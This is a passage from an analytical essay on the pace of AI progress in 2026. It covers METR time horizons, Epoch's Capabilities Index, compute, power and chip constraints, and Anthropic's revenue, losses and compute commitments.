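295 days / 2.71 = 109 days

or about 3.6 months. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. With the low figure the doubling time would be 193 days, and with the high one it would be 57. METR's own trend is more precise because it uses many models over several years.

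METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its graph on 8 May 2026, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR was evidently running out of tasks hard enough to measure the model. An essay on Mythos, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, cites a sign that its horizon was well over 16 hours. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours, but three tasks are far too few for an estimate.

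METR then added much longer tasks and published new results in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also described these results as getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. That is the same pace as between o3 and Opus 4.6, or a tenfold increase every year.

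Forecasters had expected slower progress. A post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, also calculated a tenfold yearly increase but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizeable share of companies' compute spending. That slowdown had not appeared by November. Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in January that the best horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

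The doubling time is much more robust than the horizons. If METR's human times were all too long by the same factor, every model's horizon would be too long by that factor, but the ratio between any two models' horizons would stay the same, and so would the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that an error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. No version of the analysis moved the doubling time by as much as 10%.

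An error that grew with task length would be more serious. In January, one of the measure's main creators passed on a colleague's warning that no one had timed people on most of the longer tasks (METR, 2026). If METR systematically misjudged how long those tasks take, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not rule out a similar problem, that METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people.

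Equal steps on METR's scale are not always equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A model could therefore go from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may have made progress look faster than it was while models were passing through that range. It doesn't explain the pace since o3, because o3 was already well beyond that range.

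### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, or ECI, deals with saturation by joining many benchmarks on one scale. Each model gets a number for its ability, *A*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, *s*. The expected score is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*A* − *D*)))

and a program looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the published scores at once. Most models have taken only some of the tests, but the overlaps hold the scale together, much as one can compare two runners who never met through a third who raced both. The units are arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the other scores follow from those two.

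The record score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, Epoch AI calculates. Before that, it rose by 6 points a year. Epoch's trend line includes models from after April 2026, so those models are bound to lie fairly close to it. A fairer test is to fit a line only to the eleven record-setting models up to March 2026 and see whether later models kept up. That line rises by 13.4 points a year:

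| Model | Release in 2026 | ECI score | 90% range | Line fitted up to March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | 157.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 159.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 161.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 | 162.8 |

The two records set after the interview were above the line, but by less than the uncertainty in their scores. Then no model beat Fable 5 for at least nine weeks, and by mid-August the record was about a point below the line. Records come in steps, so a shortfall like this doesn't necessarily mean that progress slowed. The lull after GPT-5 in August 2025 was longer. The record rose by only 0.3 points in more than three months before Gemini 3 Pro added almost three.

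The summer lull ended the same way. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra a score of 166, matching Epoch's trend line in late September. On Lee's separate scores for mathematics and software, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but got 164 in software, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

### Mythos Preview against the trend

Mythos Preview does not appear in Epoch's table, but Anthropic has its own version of the index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic put Mythos 5.8 points above a line through its earlier models. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos was about five months ahead of the trend. The estimate is uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure how much better Mythos was. On hacking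 tests alone, Epoch AI found it about seven months ahead.

Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's earlier models, but that did not necessarily put it ahead of the field. The writer Ramez Naam converted its result to Epoch's scale and concluded that Claude had gone from trailing OpenAI's models to narrowly leading them, with no acceleration in the field as a whole. thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3* reports this analysis and adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted it was meaningful. In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* still treated the question as open. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos, was only one point above the old line.

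By November there was better evidence about Anthropic from METR, which had examined the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). A forum user redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that the data also fitted a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one. On both readings, Anthropic's models were improving faster after the interview than a year earlier. Google DeepMind's internal index, by contrast, rose at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's October article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

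Amodei's statement about what his own company saw therefore has outside support, though the public can inspect little of the underlying evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Epoch's index rises in a straight line while METR's horizon grows exponentially, although they describe many of the same models. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. If he is right, changing the scale could make the same results show an acceleration or a slowdown, but it could not make rising scores flat. The measurements therefore rule out a stall after April, but whether progress slowed a little depends partly on the choice of scale.

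### Freelance work and open problems

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a test that left more room for scores to rise. It gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

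The score rose by almost 39 points in thirteen months, on work that is harder to grade than a programming exercise. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and the best agent still failed nearly six in ten projects. The score also can't rise sixteenfold again because it is capped at 100%, so anyone who tracks it as a ratio will soon see a slowdown that isn't evidence of slower AI progress.

Unsolved problems in mathematics have no maximum score, and no model can have found the answers in its training data. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which computer scientists had debated since 2002. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described the proof that month in *The Mathocalypse*. It settles how well fast algorithms can do on many optimization problems. One such problem is dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between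 them. The best known fast method guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum, and the proof implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as thousands of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

A month later, AI also helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single line. This tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread.

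Then on 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, which are roughly matrices with infinitely many rows and columns. Every ordinary matrix of complex numbers, if it is larger than one by one, maps some smaller space into itself, and mathematicians had wondered for decades whether the same holds for every bounded operator on a Hilbert space. Claude constructed one for which it doesn't, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras explained in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

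These proofs show that models can now do things no person had managed. They don't measure the rate of progress, because there is no common scale for scoring problems such as the Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture. They also come from mathematics, where RL should work best because a computer can check a proof line by line.

### Where progress is patchier

Some weaknesses do not shrink as models become more capable. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model that can't answer a question correctly makes something up instead of admitting that it doesn't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, published in November, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of such questions. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from late October, reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon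 scored nine points higher than Argon on the firm's overall index but guessed almost three times as often. The companies seem to be making different choices about when a model should admit ignorance.

Models are also weak at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR did rate the test designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models of a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's office and found that none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the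 standard expected of an employee.

Epoch AI cautioned in April that the acceleration since 2024 might not extend to work that is hard to check. Even among tasks with clear outcomes, time horizons vary widely. METR's January article estimated that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

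*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the strongest case that benchmarks mislead. Naam estimated from ECI scores that the best models had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours in September. That was 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure from Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compared matching models, the ratios were still 33 and 41.

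Part of this gap arises because METR's tasks are self-contained, so a newcomer could do them, whereas an OpenAI researcher gives a model messy work that depends on months of context. The 80% threshold is also strict. If a fifth of an office's tasks were impossible for reasons unrelated to their length, perhaps because the model lacked permission to open a file, the model could never succeed on more than 80% of them. A model with an internal horizon of 12 minutes could therefore still often finish a day's work.

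But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. This suggests that models are improving more slowly at everyday research than at tasks a program can grade, though the data cover only four months at one company.

### Forecasts of broad automation

If the horizon kept growing tenfold a year from a working week in autumn 2026, it would reach about 4,000 hours, or two working years, in autumn 2028. A panel polled by the Forecasting Research Institute expected broad automation much later. Asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting events) said 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June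 2026). Amodei gives his "country of geniuses" a 90% chance of arriving within ten years.

The panel's question is more demanding than METR's measure. A 50% success rate on software tasks falls far short of outperforming the best tenth of lawyers, teachers and managers, and the date depends on the occupation that AI takes longest to master. It is also unclear what a two-year horizon would mean. METR's January article pointed out that most projects lasting months require people to work together, while all of METR's tasks were self-contained. It also noted that forecasts depend heavily on whether each doubling is harder or easier than the last. In one prominent model, changing that assumption alone can move the arrival of an AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

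So the panel could accept that progress was not slowing in 2026 and still expect another two decades of work. But its members answered in April and May, before the autumn's proofs and before Fable 5.2 matched professionals on two in five freelance projects. Some of them would probably give earlier dates now.

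## What more compute costs and what could limit it

Even if Amodei is right that the technology has no ceiling, AI companies could reach a point where the next improvement isn't worth its price. Under the scaling laws, each equal gain requires multiplying compute again. A developer can go from a $10 million training run to a $100 million one and then to $1 billion, but eventually another factor of ten costs more than anyone would pay for the gain.

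### The expensive ceiling

Toby Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, makes this case about reinforcement learning (RL), using OpenAI's two graphs of o1's scores on a mathematics contest. A 100-fold increase in compute for longer reasoning raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a 100-fold increase in RL compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL needs a 10,000-fold increase in compute to match the gain from a 100-fold increase for longer reasoning. The later o3 model fitted the pattern, with its score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

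Early gains from RL took little extra compute because RL began as a tiny part of training. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, ten times as much RL adds only 9% to the total. Once RL matches pretraining, which xAI suggested had happened with its Grok 4 model in July 2025, the next tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and the one after that by about nine. Ord estimated that a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much RL. Starting from Grok 4, that would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size, and then using five years of the world's electricity.

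Ord concluded that developers would have to rely on longer reasoning, which they pay for every time a customer asks a question. In a second essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he used a METR graph to calculate what models cost per hour of human work replaced. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour on the tasks that suited it best. On tasks at the limit of its ability, which take a person an hour and a half, it cost $350 an hour, compared with $120 for a software engineer. Since o3 fails half of those tasks, each success cost about $1,050, compared with $180 for the engineer. Ord wrote that such results, like Formula 1, show what is possible without showing that it is practical.

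### What the same ability costs later

Ord warned that METR's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and might be several times too high. A LessWrong post, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…*, disputes his conclusion. It compares successive frontier models at their 50% time horizons and finds no rise in their cost relative to human labour. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost ($3.75 for an hour of that engineer's work), the horizon doubled about every three months, so expensive reasoning can't explain most of METR's trend.

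The RL estimate is also uncertain, because OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes of its graphs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that training methods have probably improved since o3. In smaller experiments, multiplying compute by the same factor improved a newer RL method more than twice as much as a standard one.

Epoch mainly replies to Ord that any given ability quickly gets cheaper. Developers train small models on the outputs of large ones, teach models to reason in fewer tokens, and run them on better chips and software. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch estimates that costs generally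 fall five- to tenfold a year, but cautions that small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

To see how the two trends combine, suppose an AI system can first do a complex programming job in 2026, for $50,000, which is also what the job is worth. Each year, a harder job becomes possible. It is worth twice as much as the previous job, but its initial cost is four times the previous job's initial cost, in line with the growth in Anthropic's spending. The cost of doing each job then falls by a factor of five each year.

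| Job first possible | Launch price | Value to customer | Price a year later | Wait until worth buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | none |
| 2027 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 | 5 months |
| 2028 | $800,000 | $200,000 | $160,000 | 10 months |
| 2029 | $3,200,000 | $400,000 | $640,000 | 16 months |

The frontier advances every 12 months, but customers get a new job worth buying only about every 17 months. The progress they can afford continues, but about 30% more slowly than at the frontier. If prices fell tenfold a year, the wait between jobs would be just under 16 months.

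Falling prices don't fully answer Ord. Someone must pay to build a large model before a small one can learn from it. If too few customers paid launch prices, developers might be unable to fund the next model, and the later discounts wouldn't happen.

### Chips and memory

Even a company with unlimited money can only buy the computing power that exists. In its 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Epoch AI concluded that training runs could probably keep growing fourfold a year, making a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, feasible by 2030. It expected electric power to run short first and chips second.

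The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from about sixfold in 2023. The leading developers' compute has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

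That share can't keep growing for long. If the two companies started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while world supply grew 2.5-fold, they would hold 80% by about the end of 2028. If supply tripled every year, as it did in 2025, they would reach 80% in 2030. After that, their compute could grow only slightly faster than world supply. Epoch calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require the world to more than double its investment in AI chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. It considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

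Memory is a more immediate problem. To write each new token, chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes, which a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips can read in less than a thousandth of a second under ideal conditions. One read can serve many users, but the chips also have to read stored calculations about each user's own text, and these grow with the text's length. Epoch estimated that the newest Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025 could together write about 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens, which are typical of long-running agents.

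Epoch expected this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens appeared, based on rough indicators, to be growing tenfold. On those estimates, the shortage was beginning in 2026, and by May the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% that year. Efficiency gains have since eased the shortage somewhat. In November, Epoch found that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

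Chipmakers are adding factories, but slowly. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. In *Is the AI compute crunch here?*, the blogger Martin Alderson doesn't expect the shortage to ease much until 2028, when many new factories open.

### Power and construction

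The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch's 2024 study projected much slower growth, with central estimates that implied 10 gigawatts for the best-supplied American company by 2030. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI now expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, about three years ahead of that estimate.

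The United States has about 1,200 GW of generating capacity and produced 477 GW on average in 2023, while AI uses tens of GW worldwide. The shortage is of large grid connections at sites where a company has permission to build. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Fluidstack, a data-centre company, is assembling 1.43 GW for Anthropic from five sites of 168 to 430 MW. Several developers are working in parallel, so no single company has to obtain every connection.

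New gas or solar plants start running three to five years after a company decides to build them, according to the 2024 study's estimate, so plants ordered now would start between late 2029 and 2031. Until then, developers depend on existing plants and those already on order, and power could plausibly hold back the fastest-growing companies in 2028 or 2029. Some will run short sooner because sites without a grid connection can't use surplus power from elsewhere in the country.

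The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, so most of those due by early 2028 are already visible in satellite images or permit records. Epoch AI measures them by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. By this measure, the largest site's capacity rose from 80,000 in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, close to its trend of doubling every seven months. In June, Epoch projected that Elon Musk's Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million in July, and that no site would be larger until a Google site reached 2 million in October 2027, followed by Meta's Hyperion at 3.7 million in January 2028. Growth from 1.1 million to 3.7 million in 18 months is a doubling every ten months, so the builders' schedules implied a slowdown from the middle of 2026. Projects added later could still restore the earlier pace, and developers can spread a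 training run over several sites.

The 2024 forecast for 2030 has held up well so far, mainly because companies secured power much faster than it assumed. The forecast did not cover whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars needed. Companies are now spending on that scale, which makes money and the worldwide supply of chips look like tighter limits than American electricity.

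### Text and tasks

Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use about 820 trillion tokens. The 2024 study estimated that between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens would be available by 2030, including images and video. At the low end, data would cap training at about 6 × 10^28 FLOP, which training runs would reach around 2029 if their compute grew fourfold each year. At the high end, data wouldn't limit training this decade. Even then, Sutskever could be right that data is running short if most of what remains is repetitive or badly written.

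Good tasks for RL are harder to count because developers keep inventing them. A single pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information. A model that writes 100,000 tokens before being graded learns very little per unit of compute, while in pretraining it gets a correction at every token. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining. The gap widens as tasks get longer, so a shortage of good grading could limit RL before a shortage of chips does.

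### Anthropic's supply

Anthropic rents most of its compute and was running short in the spring of 2026. In April it expanded its deals with Amazon and Google by several gigawatts each and added the cloud company CoreWeave as a supplier. Amazon aimed to have 1 GW of its Trainium chips running for Anthropic within the year. An investor feed, *Anthropic Tops $30B Run Rate, Secures 3.5 GW Broadcom-Google Compute Deal*, reports that the Google deal, which also involves the chip designer Broadcom, is for 3.5 GW starting in 2027.

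Anthropic couldn't wait that long, so in May it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by Musk's company xAI, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch puts the rent at up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. Colossus 1 alone gave Anthropic the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, but another AI developer already had those chips. Amodei later described the market for compute as "liquid" and said a company with enough demand might have to wait only a month or two. One buyer can get compute that quickly, but all developers can't do so at the same time.

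Anthropic has since made much longer-term commitments. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's October share filing showed up to that amount of planned compute spending, along with plans for its own data centres. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an amended filing in November listed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations running to 2045, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, less than twice what Anthropic currently spends on compute per year. The company can sign more contracts, but its existing ones are far too small for tenfold growth.

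Amodei spoke of tenfold growth in an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). "We were planning for a 10x a year growth in compute," he said, explaining why Anthropic ran short in a quarter when its revenue more than tripled. Less than a minute earlier, he had said that in a year the company would have "three times as much compute, or four times". The lower figure fits the evidence better. OpenAI estimated in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, and outside forecasters expected it to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, about four times as much.

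Tenfold growth would soon run into the power supply. In the largest data centres, computing power has doubled every seven months and electric power every ten, so computing per watt has improved about 1.43-fold a year. Ten times the compute therefore takes about seven times the power:

End of 2026: 1.4 GW × 7 = 9.8 GW

End of 2027: 9.8 GW × 7 = 69 GW

End of 2028: 69 GW × 7 = 480 GW

After three years, Anthropic would need about as much electricity as the United States generated in 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, so the data centres would cost about $18 trillion, more than half of America's yearly GDP. A company starting with a tenth of Anthropic's power would need that much electricity only 14 months later. Fourfold growth would take Anthropic to about 31 GW at the end of 2028, roughly the 2024 study's forecast for all AI data centres in the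 United States by 2030.

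## Whether revenue can pay for the computing: the bubble argument

Amodei made his rainbow remark in reply to talk of an AI bubble, but it doesn't settle whether there is one. He was describing what models can do, whereas a bubble means that investors have paid more for AI companies than the companies' profits will ever justify.

Suppose investors value an AI company at $1 trillion because they expect it to make $50 billion a year in profit by 2030 and to be worth 20 times that. The models improve on schedule, and customers use even more AI than anyone forecast. But two rivals' models improve just as quickly, all three companies cut their prices, and the first one makes only $10 billion. At 20 times profits, it is worth $200 billion. Its investors have lost 80% of their money, even though the technology improved as much as they had hoped. Similarly, internet companies' shares collapsed after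 2000 while internet use kept growing.

Conversely, if every developer hit a technical wall in the same month, they could all stop paying for larger training runs and keep selling the models they had, perhaps at a good profit. The two claims are still connected. Scaling continues only while somebody pays for it, so a crash could cause the slowdown that Amodei doesn't see.

### Ordering computing for a trillion dollars of revenue

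Amodei told Patel in February that Anthropic could go bankrupt if it ordered computing and its revenue then fell short of what it had planned for. A developer has to reserve data centres one to two years before using them. Anthropic's revenue was about $10 billion, and if it kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To meet that demand, Anthropic would have to commit in advance to $1 trillion of computing a year for about five years. If revenue then came to "even $800 billion", Amodei said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

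Anthropic would have revenue of about $800 billion if it grew ninefold a year instead of tenfold. The table starts from revenue of $10 billion at the end of 2025 and compares a $1 trillion computing order with one of $300 billion, a figure Amodei also mentioned. Like his example, it ignores every cost except computing.

| Growth per year | Yearly revenue at end of 2027 | Shortfall on a $1 trillion order | Shortfall on a $300 billion order |
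|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | $1,000 billion | none | none |
| 9-fold | $810 billion | $190 billion | none |
| 5-fold | $250 billion | $750 billion | $50 billion |
| 3-fold | $90 billion | $910 billion | $210 billion |

Amodei probably exaggerated the danger in the second row, because a company whose revenue had just grown ninefold could very likely borrow $190 billion. The danger is greater in the third row. Revenue there still grows fivefold, to $250 billion, but no lender would cover a gap of $750 billion a year for a company of that size.

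Being right about the technology would not have protected Amodei, because revenue could lag behind it. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports that he expected the "country of geniuses" in one to two years but thought trillions in revenue might take another year or two, or at the very worst five. The scaling laws are also a reason not to buy all the compute on offer. If ability rises with the logarithm of compute, spending $1 trillion instead of $300 billion brings only about half the improvement of a tenfold increase. Patel objected that this difference would still matter if a competitor spent the trillion. Amodei replied that the competitor might go bankrupt first.

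So he bought enough computing for Anthropic to profit from strong growth but not from the full tenfold, and accepted that he might have to turn customers away. He thought some rivals, which he did not name, were less careful. At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2025 he said that some companies were "YOLOing", slang for taking reckless risks, and in February he told Patel that some seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet". Amazon planned to invest $200 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion, but all three have large profits from other businesses, so the warning applies more strongly to companies that, like Anthropic, sell almost nothing but AI.

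### Profitable models, unprofitable company

Amodei argues that an AI company can be healthy and still lose money every year. In his example, a developer spends $1 billion to train a model. The next year the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes a $2 billion profit over its life. That same year, the developer spends $10 billion training the next model, so the company loses $7 billion. The first row of this table is Amodei's, and the others continue his example on the assumption that training costs stop rising in the third year.

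| Year | Revenue from current model | Cost of running it | Cost of training the next | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion | −$7 billion |
| 2 | $40 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | −$70 billion |
| 3 | $400 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | +$200 billion |

The losses grow tenfold and then turn into an enormous profit. This is risky because the newest model always costs far more than all the earlier ones have earned. If customers bought only a tenth as much in the third year, the newest model would bring in $40 billion, cost $10 billion to run and lose $70 billion over its life, while the first two models together had earned $22 billion.

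Patel objected that a developer can't treat the next model as an optional investment. If it stopped training, he said, it would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins, because it would no longer have the best model. On that view, the next model is a running cost, and no model is profitable after the developer pays for the successor it needs to keep its customers.

Amodei answered that training costs would eventually level off. Compute was growing threefold a year, while he expected AI to raise economic growth to 10 or 20% a year at most. "At some point you run out of money in the economy," he said. He described this limit on scaling two months before he told the Financial Times that the rainbow had no end. He expected better algorithms to keep improving the models after spending levelled off. This may well be right, but it is in tension with his hypothesis that clever methods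 hardly matter.

He also had to explain why competition wouldn't push profits to zero, as in the example of the three companies that cut their prices. He compared AI to cloud computing, where entering the market costs so much that only three or four large companies compete. Economists call the result a Cournot equilibrium. Each company decides in advance how much capacity to build, and holds back a little because extra capacity would lower the price of everything it sells. This keeps prices above costs. Amodei thought AI companies would do better than cloud companies because AI models differ more from each other than cloud services do. He allowed one exception, which is that anybody could enter the market if AI becomes able to build AI models by itself.

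### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million the next year and $4.6 billion the year after, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Amodei had given Patel much larger figures of $100 million, $1 billion and $9–10 billion. His figures match the run-rate at the end of each year, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied up to a full year. When a company is growing fast, its run-rate is well above its revenue for the year. Revenue grew about ninefold in 2024 and twelvefold in 2025, so his "10x" growth figure holds on either measure.

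Anthropic published a prospectus for its share sale in October 2026 and amended it in November, which made it possible to follow its 2026 finances by quarter. The totals come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and the first-quarter figures are calculated by subtraction.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compared with previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
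|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | 2.3 times | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 2.4 times | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 1.5 times | −$0.6 billion |

At Anthropic's developer conference in May, Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold growth "and yet we saw 80x", as VentureBeat reported. Anthropic's revenue has never risen 80-fold in a year. Its run-rate had been $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), and reached $30 billion in the spring, so it had more than tripled. Tripling four times in a row gives

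3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81

and "80x" is therefore what a year of such quarters would have produced. Revenue booked during the quarter rose more slowly, because it includes the smaller months at the start. At that pace a year would bring about 28-fold growth. Had revenue tripled in each of the next two quarters, Anthropic would have taken in $43 billion in the third. The actual $17 billion was about twelve times the figure for a year earlier.

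Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, a 4.6-fold annual rate. By Amodei's arithmetic, a company that bought computing for tenfold growth would go bankrupt if it grew fivefold, and this rate is slightly lower. The year as a whole may still come out close to his February line. If revenue grew another 47% in the fourth quarter, it would reach $25 billion for the quarter, or $100 billion annualized. But another year at that pace would raise the annualized figure to about $460 billion at the end of 2027, less than half of the $1 trillion he had declined to bet on.

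The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz blamed the slower quarter mainly on Anthropic's products. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he wrote that people disliked several of the company's Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, and he expected growth to pick up again. If he is right, Anthropic's growth slowed partly because a competitor's model had improved, so the slowdown is little evidence that AI progress was stalling.

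### An $80.7 billion loss with almost no cash in it

In its October prospectus, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the six months from January to June 2026. About $72.4 billion of the loss came mainly from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes rose in value as investors valued Anthropic more highly, and the company had to record that rise as a loss. For example, if a company borrows $1 billion this way and its shares then triple in value, the lender holds a claim worth about $3 billion, and the company has to record the extra $2 billion as a loss even though it has paid nobody.

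*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports another $8.7 billion of non-cash charges on other financial instruments. Together the two amounts slightly exceed the net loss. The operating loss, which excludes these charges, was $693 million. The business took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out, partly because of the timing of customer and supplier payments.

Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, called Anthropic "nowhere near profitable" and pointed to its $42 billion loss in 2025. About $34 billion of that loss was an accounting charge. The criticism was still fair for 2025, when operating costs were nearly three times revenue, but by the third quarter of 2026 those costs exceeded revenue by only 3%.

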